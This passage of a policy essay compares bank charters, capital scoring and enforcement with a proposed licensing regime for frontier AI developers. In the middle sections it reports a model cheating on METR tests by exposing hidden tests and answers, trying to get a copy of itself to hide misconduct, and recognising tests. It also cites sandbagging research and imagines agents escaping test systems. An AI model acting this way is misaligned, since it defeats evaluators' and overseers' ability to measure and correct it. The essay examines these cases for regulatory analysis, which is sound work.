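### How an unchanged model gets a better score

None of these remedies would fix another fault in the ECAR formula, which is that it scores models relative to the current leader. Suppose a rival builds an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, and that agent becomes the new 1 on the scale. If the other scores adjust in proportion, Model X's top estimate for autonomy falls from 0.85 to about 0.43 and its ECAR from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X then leaves the strictest tier, although it can do as much damage as before. A 28% improvement by the leader would be enough to move it out of that tier. Reach works the same way, so Model X's score would also fall if another company's chatbot gained users.

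Mehta presents the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps pace with the industry. It works for deciding which developers matter most, and international regulators also score the largest banks' importance relative to one another. But it doesn't suit decisions about how strictly to isolate a particular model, which should depend on that model's own risk, just as a bank's risk-weighted assets don't fall because another bank has made worse loans.

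The fault also affects the industry-wide part of the scheme. Mehta would tighten everyone's requirements when the leading laboratories' combined ECAR rises quickly, as bank regulators can when lending booms. If every laboratory's agents became twice as autonomous in the same year, every autonomy score would stay the same, and combined ECAR would rise only if computing or reach did. He adds two other signals, results from tests of dangerous abilities and the speed of progress on standard tasks, but regulators would have to rely on those alone to detect that year's change in autonomy. Scoring autonomy against a fixed list of abilities would be better, even if officials had to extend the list every year.

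Computing power is a weak base too, for the reasons that Ball and Ramakrishnan give. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also says it should not be the only test, partly because it ignores how widely people use a model, which Mehta's reach factor takes into account.

A model's reach also depends on whether the barriers around it hold. A fully isolated model would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for powerful models. That minimum would have to be about 0.17 to keep Model X in the top tier, even if Model X were the most autonomous system in the industry. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came out of an internal test, so a score based on the company's plans would have given them very little reach.

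### Capability thresholds

Developers' own safety policies use a simpler method, naming dangerous abilities in advance and promising extra safeguards for any model that has them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classes models as "High" or "Critical" in several fields. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and adds safeguards for both. None reached High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of better AI.

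These thresholds resemble the category lines in prompt corrective action because crossing one brings new duties, but they aren't based on a continuous measure like the capital ratio. An official can see a bank's capital fall from 10% to 9% and ask questions before it reaches 8%, but a model that has just reached High and one that is close to Critical carry the same label. The labels also can't be added up. A company with three High models isn't necessarily three times as dangerous as a company with one, and it may be more dangerous than that if the models can work together.

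A threshold avoids several of the difficulties with money and scores. It depends only on whether the model can do a particular thing, so nobody has to put a price on a stolen pathogen design or assume that the company could pay for it, and the model can be the first of its kind. But at present the developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, decides whether the model has passed, and can change the policy. Mehta notes that Anthropic's earlier policies included commitments to pause, which the company's 2026 rewrite replaced with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Congress would have to write the duties into law before a threshold could bind a company the way a capital category binds a bank.

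### Three readings of one model

Scores and thresholds both depend on tests, and a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different results. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run.

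Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted the hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
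| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be exempt under the reading from METR's usual practice and covered under the other two readings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest reading puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. International regulators abandoned banks' own models of operational risk when the results varied this widely.

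The right way to count cheating depends on the purpose of the measurement, so more careful marking wouldn't settle the question. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, but an official worried about cyberattacks might count it as success, since a model that breaks into its own test has shown a relevant skill. Excluding the cheating attempts removed the data from several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative.

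METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress. That judgement was reasonable, but a company could challenge it in court far more easily than a bank can challenge its own balance sheet. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

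### Models that recognise tests

METR also saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. Mehta cites research showing that some frontier models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise. A borrower may tidy up the accounts before an examiner comes, but the loan doesn't perform differently during the examination.

This undermines the robustness score in particular. Suppose Model X's successor scores 0.90 instead of 0.62. Its developer may have made it more reliable, or it may have become better at noticing tests and behaving well during them. METR draws the same conclusion about its own work. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included Sol trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less.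 A rise in a bank's capital ratio, by contrast, is a good sign if the bank's accounts are honest.

According to METR, tests before release can't settle which explanation is right, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. An examiner with that access could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test. But the score would then depend on the examiner's judgement, and a ratio is meant to reduce that dependence.

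### Whether rough estimates are good enough

Mehta replies that risk weights are also rough estimates, and have still proved useful. He thinks a score is worth having because it requires companies to write down an estimate, ties that estimate to restrictions and lets outsiders review it.

The reply has some merit. Model X's laboratory would have to state what its agent can reach, and many companies might learn something by trying to do the same. But regulators can tell from losses in banks' accounts when a risk weight is wrong. They would have no comparable way to correct an ECAR of 3 × 10²⁵ that should have been 6 × 10²⁵, because nobody knows how much harm a unit of ECAR represents. Mehta concedes that AI has no accounting identity to audit, that no market continually reprices a laboratory's risk, and that the scores could give false assurance. He sees the scores as something to test in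 a pilot.

The precision a score needs depends on how officials use it. An error does little harm if the score only decides which model an examiner looks at first, but it does great harm if officials can close a company because of its score, as they can close a bank because of its capital ratio. Using the cautious end of each estimate, as Mehta does, protects the public against scores that are too low, but only while the ranges are fairly narrow. With cheating excluded, the top of METR's range for Sol is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. A regulator who used the top of ranges that wide would put every frontier model in the strictest tier, and the score would no longer distinguish between them.

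## What the charter gives in return, and how firms avoid it

Nobody has found a measure that would make the owners of AI developers cautious in the way that capital makes a bank's owners cautious. A charter can also make owners cautious if its loss would hurt them badly. How much it would hurt depends on what the government gives the company in return for accepting supervision.

### The benefits of a national bank charter

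| | Full-service national bank | National trust bank | State bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deposits | Yes | Generally no | Yes |
| FDIC insurance | Needs it and must apply | Generally none | Usually needs it and must apply |
| Account at the Federal Reserve | May apply | May apply | May apply |
| Freedom from some state laws | Yes | Yes | Generally no |

A state charter is enough to take deposits, but deposit insurance and a Federal Reserve account each require another agency's consent. A national bank's founders must apply to the FDIC for insurance, although the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* reads as though the bank becomes insured automatically when it joins the Federal Reserve System. National trust banks have no FDIC insurance, according to Venable's *National Trust Bank Charters* (2026).

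A bank with a master account at the Federal Reserve can use the central bank's payment systems directly. Banks without one often have to rely on a partner that has one. Custodia, a cryptocurrency bank with a Wyoming charter, applied for an account in 2020. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City confirmed that Custodia was eligible but turned it down in January 2023, citing its business model. A federal appeals court held that Reserve Banks may refuse eligible banks. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to The Block's *Supreme Court rejects Custodia Bank's bid for Fed master account* (2026).

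Judge Timothy Tymkovich dissented when the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026). He argued that Congress had ordered the Reserve Banks to make their services available to eligible banks. No bank can operate today without an account at a Reserve Bank, he wrote, so the ruling gives the Reserve Banks a veto over the states' power to charter banks. The Reserve Bank replied that Custodia could use another bank's account. But that bank could drop Custodia at any time, and some payment services are open only to banks with their own accounts. According to Freshfields' *Chartering a New Path Toward Banking* (2025), national trust banks must also apply separately for an account, and the Federal Reserve can refuse them.

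The main benefit that comes with the national charter itself is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides some state laws. Under the U.S. Code's *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified*, a national bank can ignore a state consumer finance law only if the law:

- discriminates against national banks;
- prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of a national bank's powers;
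- conflicts with certain other federal laws.

Congress set these limits in 2010. It also required national banks' subsidiaries to obey state law and confirmed that state attorneys general can sue national banks. In 2024 the Supreme Court considered a New York law that requires banks to pay interest on money that home buyers set aside for taxes and insurance. A lower court had exempted Bank of America because the law would "exert control over" its powers. According to the summary on FindLaw, the Supreme Court found that the lower court had not properly examined whether the law significantly interfered with those powers.

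Preemption still saves a company from adapting its products to many states' rules. American Banker's *Why trust charters brought crypto companies into the fold* describes this as a major attraction for cryptocurrency companies, which could replace multiple state regulators with a single federal one.

### Whether a valuable charter makes owners cautious

Deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, but many banks got into trouble in the 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether growing competition was the cause. If competition had reduced the value of banks' charters, their owners would have had less to lose by gambling with insured deposits.

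Keeley measured charter value by adding the market value of a bank's shares to its debts and dividing by the book value of its assets. The example bank has $100 billion of assets and $93.5 billion of debts. If investors value its shares at $9.5 billion, the ratio is 1.03. The extra $3 billion is roughly the value they place on the charter and anything else the accounts leave out, such as the bank's reputation.

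The working-paper version of *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* used data on 85 large banks from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with higher measured charter values had more capital relative to their assets and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners would lose money if the bank failed. The interest rates are the better evidence because Keeley measured capital at market value, so a high share price automatically raised both the measured charter value and the capital ratio.

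Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz set out the theory in a 2000 paper. Suppose a bank with no capital takes $100 of insured deposits and will owe $106 in a year. It can lend prudently and get back $110, or it can gamble on loans that return $114 nine times in ten and $60 otherwise. The gamble returns less on average, $108.60, but the insurer bears the loss when the loans fail. The bank's average profit is therefore $7.20 from gambling and $4 from prudent lending.

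Riskier lending would earn the bank an extra $3.20 but carries a one-in-ten chance of losing the charter. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, a profit of $4 a year, starting next year, is worth $36 now. A one-in-ten chance of losing that costs the bank $3.60 on average, which is more than the extra $3.20, so the bank lends prudently.

If competition then forces the bank to pay depositors $107, its prudent profit falls to $3 a year. The risk of losing the charter now costs it $2.70, less than the $3.30 it gains by gambling, so it gambles.

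A capital requirement makes gambling less attractive, but if shareholders expect to earn more than the bank's loans pay, it also reduces profits and so makes the charter less valuable. If the owners had to put in $10 and expected 15% on it, gambling would gain them $2.56 and the risk of losing the charter would cost them $2.25, so they would still gamble. Stopping them would take about $21 of capital. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz recommended combining capital requirements with limits on the interest that banks pay depositors, which would protect banks' profits.

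Later research makes this link less certain. Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found that banks' loan losses fell after states let them open branches more freely, although the added competition should have reduced charter values. Better-run banks seem to have taken business from worse ones. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that banks with little competition can charge borrowers more, which may push the borrowers into riskier projects. Natalya Martynova, Lev Ratnovski and Razvan Vlahu argued that a profitable main business also lets a bank borrow more for risky side bets. That may explain why some very profitable banks made large bets of this kind before 2008.

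González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, studied 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks in countries with stricter regulation had lower charter values and more incentive to take risks. This does not prove that the rules caused the risk, because countries with weak banks may write stricter rules. But the finding is compatible with the study of nineteenth-century towns, where banks became safer when it was harder for rivals to open, because keeping competitors out raises a bank's profits while restricting what the bank can do lowers them.

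### Choosing a supervisor, or doing without one

A bank can switch between a national and a state charter and keep most of its benefits. The OCC and many state agencies depend on banks' fees, so they have a reason to accommodate them, and state examiners tend to be more lenient than federal ones.

In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, converted its national bank into a federal savings bank. This moved the bank from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision and removed the parent company from the Federal Reserve's oversight. The Washington Post reported in 2008 that thrift officials had courted Countrywide and presented themselves as a less antagonistic regulator. Less than a year after the switch, Countrywide was in so much trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. The switch shows that a large firm could choose a new regulator just as its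 risks were becoming serious, though it can't explain most of Countrywide's losses, because the company had already made many of its worst loans.

Research on banks that switch regulators is mixed. Richard Rosen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that banks often earned higher returns after changing federal regulators, and thought competition between agencies was mostly beneficial. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, found in 2014 that regulators gave newly arrived banks better ratings than similar banks they already supervised, which suggests that agencies compete by being lenient. In 2010 Congress generally barred banks under a serious enforcement order from changing their charters unless their old and new regulators agree on how to fix the problem.

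A company can also choose a type of bank that brings less supervision. Some states, notably Utah, charter industrial loan companies, which have FDIC insurance and can do most kinds of banking but can't offer ordinary current accounts. A company that owns one avoids the Federal Reserve's supervision of bank holding companies, so a carmaker can own one and keep making cars. Freshfields reported in September 2025 that Ford, GM, Stellantis and Nissan had applications pending.

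Lenders that take no deposits don't need a bank charter. Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru found that these lenders nearly doubled their share of new American home loans between 2007 and 2015. They attributed about 60% of this growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30% to better technology. Many of these lenders borrow from banks, so some of the risk returns to the supervised companies. In the 1860s Congress taxed the notes of state banks, which limited one way of avoiding the national system. The tax worked because it applied to an activity, regardless of who carried it out.

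AI developers could avoid supervision in similar ways, by staying just under a threshold or choosing a lenient verifier. Congress could bar a developer from changing verifiers while it had unresolved safety findings, much as it limited charter switching by troubled banks.

### What a government could offer a chartered developer

**The right to sell.** Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's office calls the charter's terms a "mandatory price of entry into the AI industry". But developers can already sell their models without a charter, so most would see the requirement as a new burden. A charter would be more valuable to them if it protected them from sudden bans. In June 2026 the government's export controls forced Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide overnight, and it took two weeks to restore them. A charter could list the only grounds on which officials may stop a model, but a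 new danger might not be on the list. And unless the law also limited export controls, a chartered developer could end up like Custodia, with a charter but without permission it needed from another agency.

**One national rule.** According to Hendrix, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years in return for new federal duties. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Evidence from banking gives his concern some support. In 2004 the OCC exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks in states with such laws then made more loans with penalties for early repayment. They also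 found that competing lenders responded by making riskier loans.

A narrower preemption rule, like the one national banks have now, would override only state laws that significantly interfered with a chartered developer's work, and courts would still have to decide what counts as significant. Jayapal's framework would let states adopt stricter rules, so it does not offer this protection.

**Limits on liability.** In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to protect developers from state laws that hold them liable when other people misuse their models, according to the National Law Review. The objection to capping liability is that it would make even rich developers judgment-proof. A $20 billion cap would hardly affect a company worth $5 billion, but it would give a company worth $500 billion less reason to be careful. The cap would do less harm if it didn't protect developers that broke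 their charters or hid test results.

**Public contracts.** The government could choose to buy AI only from chartered developers, which would make even a voluntary charter worth having. But a developer that earned $1 billion of its $20 billion in revenue from the government might give up the contracts rather than get a charter. Departments that relied on its models would also press officials to keep buying, and a president could use contracts to reward friendly companies.

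Congress could also give these benefits away before it creates a charter. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the White House plan, which the industry praised, would override state liability laws without creating a new federal rulemaking agency. If Congress passed that plan, a later charter would have much less to offer firms in exchange for supervision.

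### Three companies that might escape

A foreign bank needs government permission to open an American branch, and a foreign AI developer could likewise need a charter to sell in the United States. The government could enforce this through the American companies that host the developer's model or pay for it. Demis Hassabis would apply his proposed testing body's standards to models from every country. TechCentral, a South African news site, notes that he has not explained how the body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Zhipu AI to take part. Even a perfectly enforced sales ban would not stop a criminal abroad from using a foreign model to attack an American hospital.

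It is even harder to regulate a model whose weights anyone can download. An authority could require an American developer to get approval before publishing the weights, but withdrawing the charter afterwards would punish the company without making the model safer. A foreign publisher would not need approval. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure than technological barriers do. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws, but less so for biological weapons, because hospitals can't quickly protect everyone from a new disease.

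An American charter could cover a company that moved its training abroad, because the charter would bind the whole company. The OCC could supervise JPMorgan's London traders, for example, because they worked for an American bank. But an examiner of AI companies would need the host country's permission to inspect a data centre there, and a shutdown order might work only if the company obeyed it.

Calder, the fictional laboratory, could more easily escape supervision if it sold its training team to an independent foreign company and then bought the finished model from that company. To prevent this, the law could forbid chartered companies to sell any model unless examiners had been able to inspect its training. Foreign companies that never sold to Americans would remain outside the system. Calder probably wouldn't move abroad just to save on paperwork, but it might if officials delayed every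 new training run.

### Protecting profits without protecting incumbents

The theory of charter value suggests protecting developers' profits. A company that expects to earn a great deal for many years has a reason not to release a dangerous model, and with fewer rivals it would have less reason to rush. But this protection would raise prices and reduce choice. It would also give today's leading developers more money to lobby and, like the profitable banks before 2008, to take larger risks.

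Opening the charter to every company that met the standards would avoid much of this, but competition would pass many of the charter's benefits on to customers. If every developer saved $50 million a year by escaping state rules, they would probably cut prices, and each would have little extra profit to lose.

Frontier AI developers may not need artificial protection from rivals, however. The cost of training already keeps most rivals out, and the leading developers have spent billions of dollars on chips and research that would be worth far less if they could no longer sell AI in the United States. They therefore have something to lose even under an open charter. Adding costly duties that have little to do with safety, as Jayapal's framework does, would leave them with less to lose.

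Charter value would do least to restrain a developer that was already falling behind. Suppose Calder fell so far behind that its owners expected to close it within a year. With few future profits to protect, they might rush out a poorly tested model to catch up, much as the nearly insolvent thrifts of the 1980s gambled to recover. Supervisors would need to watch such a company more closely just when it was least able to pay for supervision.

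## Closing a bank, and whether a government could close an AI developer

If a developer starts taking reckless risks because it is falling behind, supervisors need a way to stop it. Bank supervisors can start by getting a private promise from the bank and can go as far as closing it. They rarely close a bank that can still pay its debts, and most of their reasons for holding back would apply to AI developers too.

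### The enforcement ladder

If a bank doesn't fix a matter requiring attention, the OCC can escalate. Under the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a staff manual revised in August, officials should intervene no more than is reasonably necessary, but move faster against large or complex banks. Where possible, they should present a proposed measure to the bank within 180 days of starting the review that showed the need for it.

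The table lists the main measures and the section of Title 12 of the U.S. Code that authorizes each. Most of the counts come from the OCC's annual report for the year to September 2025, which the Treasury's inspector general published (Treasury OIG, 2026).

| Measure | Section | Effect | Times used in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | None | The board privately promises to fix a problem; not legally binding | Not published |
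| Formal agreement | 1818 | A public promise; a breach can lead to fines, but a court won't enforce it | 12 |
| Cease-and-desist order | 1818(b) | The bank must stop a practice or repair its effects, and a court can enforce this | 11 |
| Fine | 93(b), 1818(i) | Up to $1 million or 1% of assets a day for the worst violations, before adjustment for inflation | 2, totalling $450 million |
| Removal or ban of a banker | 1818(e) | Can end a career in banking | 40 |
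| Limit on growth | 1818(b), 1831o | The bank can't add assets; usually part of an order, or automatic when capital is low | Not counted separately |
| Receivership | 191, 1821(c) | The FDIC takes over the bank | 2 |
| Forfeiture of the charter | 93(a), 93(d) | The bank loses the right to exist | None listed |

The OCC took 25 formal actions against banks that year, in a system of 1,010 institutions. Both fines were against TD Bank's American banks for failing to stop money laundering. The annual report doesn't count receiverships, but the OCC closed two small national banks in the same period, in Lindsay, Oklahoma, and Santa Anna, Texas, and suspected fraud at both.

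A bank's directors usually consent to an order. If they refuse, the OCC files charges, an administrative judge holds a hearing and recommends a decision, and the Comptroller makes the final decision. The bank can appeal that decision to a federal court. If the bank could become insolvent or seriously weaker in the meantime, the OCC can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to block it. Deliberately breaking a final cease-and-desist order is a ground for receivership, even if the bank is solvent.

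The OCC can also act on weak controls that don't threaten a bank's finances. Under a separate set of safety standards, for example, it can demand a plan to fix serious or repeated failings in computer security. If the bank doesn't produce or follow an acceptable plan, the OCC must order it to correct the failings. An AI authority would need a similar power for failings that hurt only outsiders.

### Taking the charter of a solvent bank

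Closing a failed bank limits the losses of depositors and the insurance fund, while revoking a solvent bank's charter is a punishment that ends a business able to pay everyone it owes. The law has allowed such revocations since 1864. Under the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*, a national bank forfeits all its rights if its directors knowingly break the National Bank Act or let its staff break it. The Comptroller must first sue and prove the violation in federal court.

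In 1992, after the collapse of BCCI, an international bank that had laundered drug money, Congress added another route. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the Comptroller must notify the bank that it may lose its charter and must schedule a hearing. After a conviction for certain cash-reporting crimes, the Comptroller may do this but doesn't have to. The Comptroller then weighs five factors:

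- how far directors and senior executives knew of the crime or took part;
- whether the bank had policies meant to prevent it;
- whether the bank cooperated with investigators;
- whether it has improved its controls since;
- whether closure would leave the local community short of banking services.

The OCC has not closed a solvent bank by either route in any well-known case. One reason is that prosecutors avoid the convictions that would lead to a hearing. In 2012 HSBC admitted it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels laundering money through its American bank. According to a House committee report, the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended prosecution, but the department's leaders settled for $1.9 billion and a promise to reform. Lanny Breuer, who ran the criminal division, said charges would almost certainly have cost HSBC its American banking licence and would have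 destabilised the banking system.

In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering. Prosecutors charged it under the general conspiracy law, so the conviction didn't require a hearing on its charter. TD paid about $3 billion in all, and the OCC capped the assets of its American banks at $434 billion.

Both cases suggest that a penalty can be too severe to use. An AI charter could have the same problem, since the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal promises "serious, mandatory consequences" for violations. The 1992 law is better designed because it requires a hearing but not closure.

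### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Regulators restricted Wells Fargo without closing it. Its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank was profitable throughout. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing until it improved its governance and controls, and announced that the company would replace four directors (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The limit was $1.95 trillion, the company's total assets at the end of 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018).

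The Federal Reserve had never before limited the size of a whole company. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Hobbled By The Fed, $400M In Profits At Risk* reported that Wells Fargo expected to earn $300 million to $400 million less that year, or under 2% of its 2017 profit. The cost grew over time. JPMorgan Chase's assets rose from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo's stayed below the cap.

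The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after the company had improved its risk management and completed an outside review (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Fed ended the rest of the order in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

Wells Fargo's customers kept their accounts while the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets, and the Federal Reserve could adjust the cap, as it did in 2020 to let the bank lend to small businesses during the pandemic. The cap was therefore a credible threat in a way that closure was not. But Wells Fargo took more than seven years to satisfy the Federal Reserve. That delay may be tolerable when the problem is poor management of sales staff, but an authority couldn't wait seven years for an AI developer to secure a dangerous model.

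### First National Bank of Lindsay

The First National Bank of Lindsay had one office and reported $108 million of assets. Its chief executive, Danny Seibel, lent money to friends and neighbours who never repaid it, and falsified the bank's records to make the loans look sound, according to the Justice Department's *Former President and CEO of Failed Oklahoma Bank Pleads Guilty*. He pleaded guilty to bank fraud in May 2026. Treasury OIG's *Failed Bank Limited Review of First National Bank of Lindsay* (2025) found that the altered records hid the bad loans from examiners. Once the bank recognised its losses, it had no capital left.

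The OCC appointed the FDIC as receiver on Friday 18 October 2024. The bank was one of two US banks to fail that year (American Banker, *Former CEO of failed Okla. bank indicted on fraud charges*). It had reported deposits of $97.5 million, about $7.1 million of which was above the insurance limit (ABA Banking Journal, *Oklahoma bank closed by OCC*, 2024).

The FDIC's *Failed Bank Information for The First National Bank of Lindsay* lists seven bids from other banks. First Bank & Trust, from nearby Duncan, won by offering a premium of 6.67%, about $6 million, for the insured deposits. Another bidder offered 7.51%, about $7.3 million, for all the deposits. But the FDIC would then have had to protect the uninsured depositors in full, which would probably have cost more than the extra $1.3 million. The law generally requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs the insurance fund least.

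The FDIC moved the insured deposits to First Bank & Trust and made half of the uninsured money available there. Uninsured depositors could claim the rest from whatever the receiver recovered. The closure cost the insurance fund an estimated $42.3 million, or 39% of the bank's last reported assets.

Receivership works because others can take over both a failed bank's debts and its assets. A $5,000 deposit is worth the same at any insured bank, and other banks will pay to gain the customer. A sound loan keeps its value under a new owner because the borrower owes the same payments. The bank that took over Santa Anna's deposits in June 2025 also bought some of its assets, according to American Banker's *OCC shutters small Texas bank due to suspected fraud* (2025). The FDIC can pay insured depositors from its own fund and take years to sell the remaining assets.

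The law also gives the FDIC control at once, so shareholders can't hold up a sale. Banks can't file for ordinary bankruptcy. If the FDIC can't find a buyer in time, it can run a temporary "bridge bank", as it did with Silicon Valley Bank, where it offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay.

### Continental Illinois

Receivership is harder when a bank is large and most of its funding is uninsured. Continental Illinois, in Chicago, had about $40 billion of assets and was the seventh-largest bank in the country. It had bought about $1 billion of loans, mostly to oil and gas companies, from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. In May 1984 rumours that Continental was bankrupt started a run by foreign depositors, most of whose deposits were far above the insurance limit.

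Regulators feared for the nearly 2,300 smaller banks that kept money at Continental. Sixty-six of them had more money there than their entire capital, and another 113 had an amount equal to at least half their capital. The FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, took over billions of dollars of bad loans and became the owner of 80% of the company. Regulators replaced the top managers, and the shareholders lost almost everything. The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion. That September the Comptroller told Congress that regulators would not let the 11 largest banks fail, and a congressman replied that the country now had a new kind of bank, "too big to fail".

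Congressional staff later calculated that if Continental had been closed and its creditors had lost 10 cents on the dollar, none of the smaller banks would have lost all its capital. If creditors had lost 60 cents, 27 would have. The FDIC's eventual loss was less than 3% of Continental's assets, so regulators probably overestimated the direct damage because they looked at how much the smaller banks had deposited instead of how much they would lose. But the calculation leaves out panic, which could have spread to other banks even if the losses were small.

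### Revoking an AI developer's charter

Suppose Calder AI, the fictional laboratory, now sells its model to 4,000 businesses. The chartering authority finds that Calder's managers hid several incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test systems, and revokes the charter. Bank regulators avoid closing institutions that have plenty of money, as Calder does.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Calder has copies in its data centre and its backups, and the cloud companies that sell access to the model have copies too. Some large developers have given partners much broader rights. Microsoft, for example, announced in October 2025 that it would have rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. If revoking a licence bound only the developer, its partners could keep running the model, so the law would have to cover everyone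 who holds the weights.

If the authority closed Calder, consumers could switch to another chatbot in minutes. A hospital that uses Calder's model to summarise patients' notes would have to test a replacement first, because another model makes different mistakes. Calder's agents might also be halfway through paying invoices or rewriting software when the authority switched them off. The authority would need to give most customers some weeks to move, while the company it had just judged unfit kept operating under supervision.

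The model's weights would be easiest to steal while the company was collapsing and its staff were looking for other jobs. If Calder has 60 security staff at $500,000 each a year, keeping them for six months would cost $15 million. Keeping the model running for customers would cost far more, since the chips alone rent for $25 million a month. The FDIC can pay such costs from its insurance fund, but an AI authority would have no such fund unless Congress created one.

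Selling a bank's loans doesn't make them more dangerous, but selling Calder's weights might put a dangerous model in the hands of someone less careful. If Calder lost its license because its managers were dishonest, and the model was sound, a better-run company could safely take it over. If Calder lost its license because nobody could control the model, a sale would only move the danger to the buyer. The most likely buyers would be Calder's rivals, and a sale to one of them would further concentrate an industry of five to ten companies.

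Without a special law, Calder's assets might end up in an ordinary bankruptcy court, which usually seeks the best price for creditors. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, its customers' DNA data was among its most valuable assets. Several states objected to the sale. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder eventually bought it after a bidding contest with a drug maker. A law on AI charters would need to let the authority veto a buyer, or order the company to delete the weights and compensate its creditors.

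**Copies already released.** Revoking Calder's license can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It might even make those copies slightly more dangerous, because Calder would no longer warn users about newly discovered flaws or publish fixes.

### Limits on growth, training and release

Measures short of closure avoid many of these problems because the company, its staff and its security stay in place.

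| Measure | Closest equivalent in banking | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Wells Fargo's asset cap | Rapid expansion by a badly run company | Better models trained with the same computing power |
| Ban on new large training runs | Ban on a line of business | A more dangerous successor | Harm from existing models |
| Limit on release | Conditions on a new product | Misuse by the public | Theft, or harm inside the company |
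| Limit on internal use | Order to stop an unsafe practice | Accidents in testing and research | Harm from models already on sale |
| Removal of managers | Removal and prohibition orders | Repeated concealment or recklessness | Faults that the managers didn't cause |

The growth cap is the best known of the banking measures, but a cap on an AI developer's computing power would weaken over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could do almost three times as much with the same computing power after a year, and about 2,000 times as much by the end of a cap as long as Wells Fargo's. An authority would have to lower the cap regularly, or limit what the developer could train as well as how much computing power it used.

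The US government has already limited a model's release by request, without a law to require it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners in June 2026, at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later. The limited release came two weeks after export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, so OpenAI had reason to agree. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, fears that a president could use such informal power to help one political party or a favoured company. It suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

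The OCC's temporary orders offer a model for halting an AI developer's work, because they take effect at once and a bank can quickly challenge them in court. A similar order might let the licensing authority stop a release or an internal test for 30 days while it gathered evidence.

### Wind-down plans

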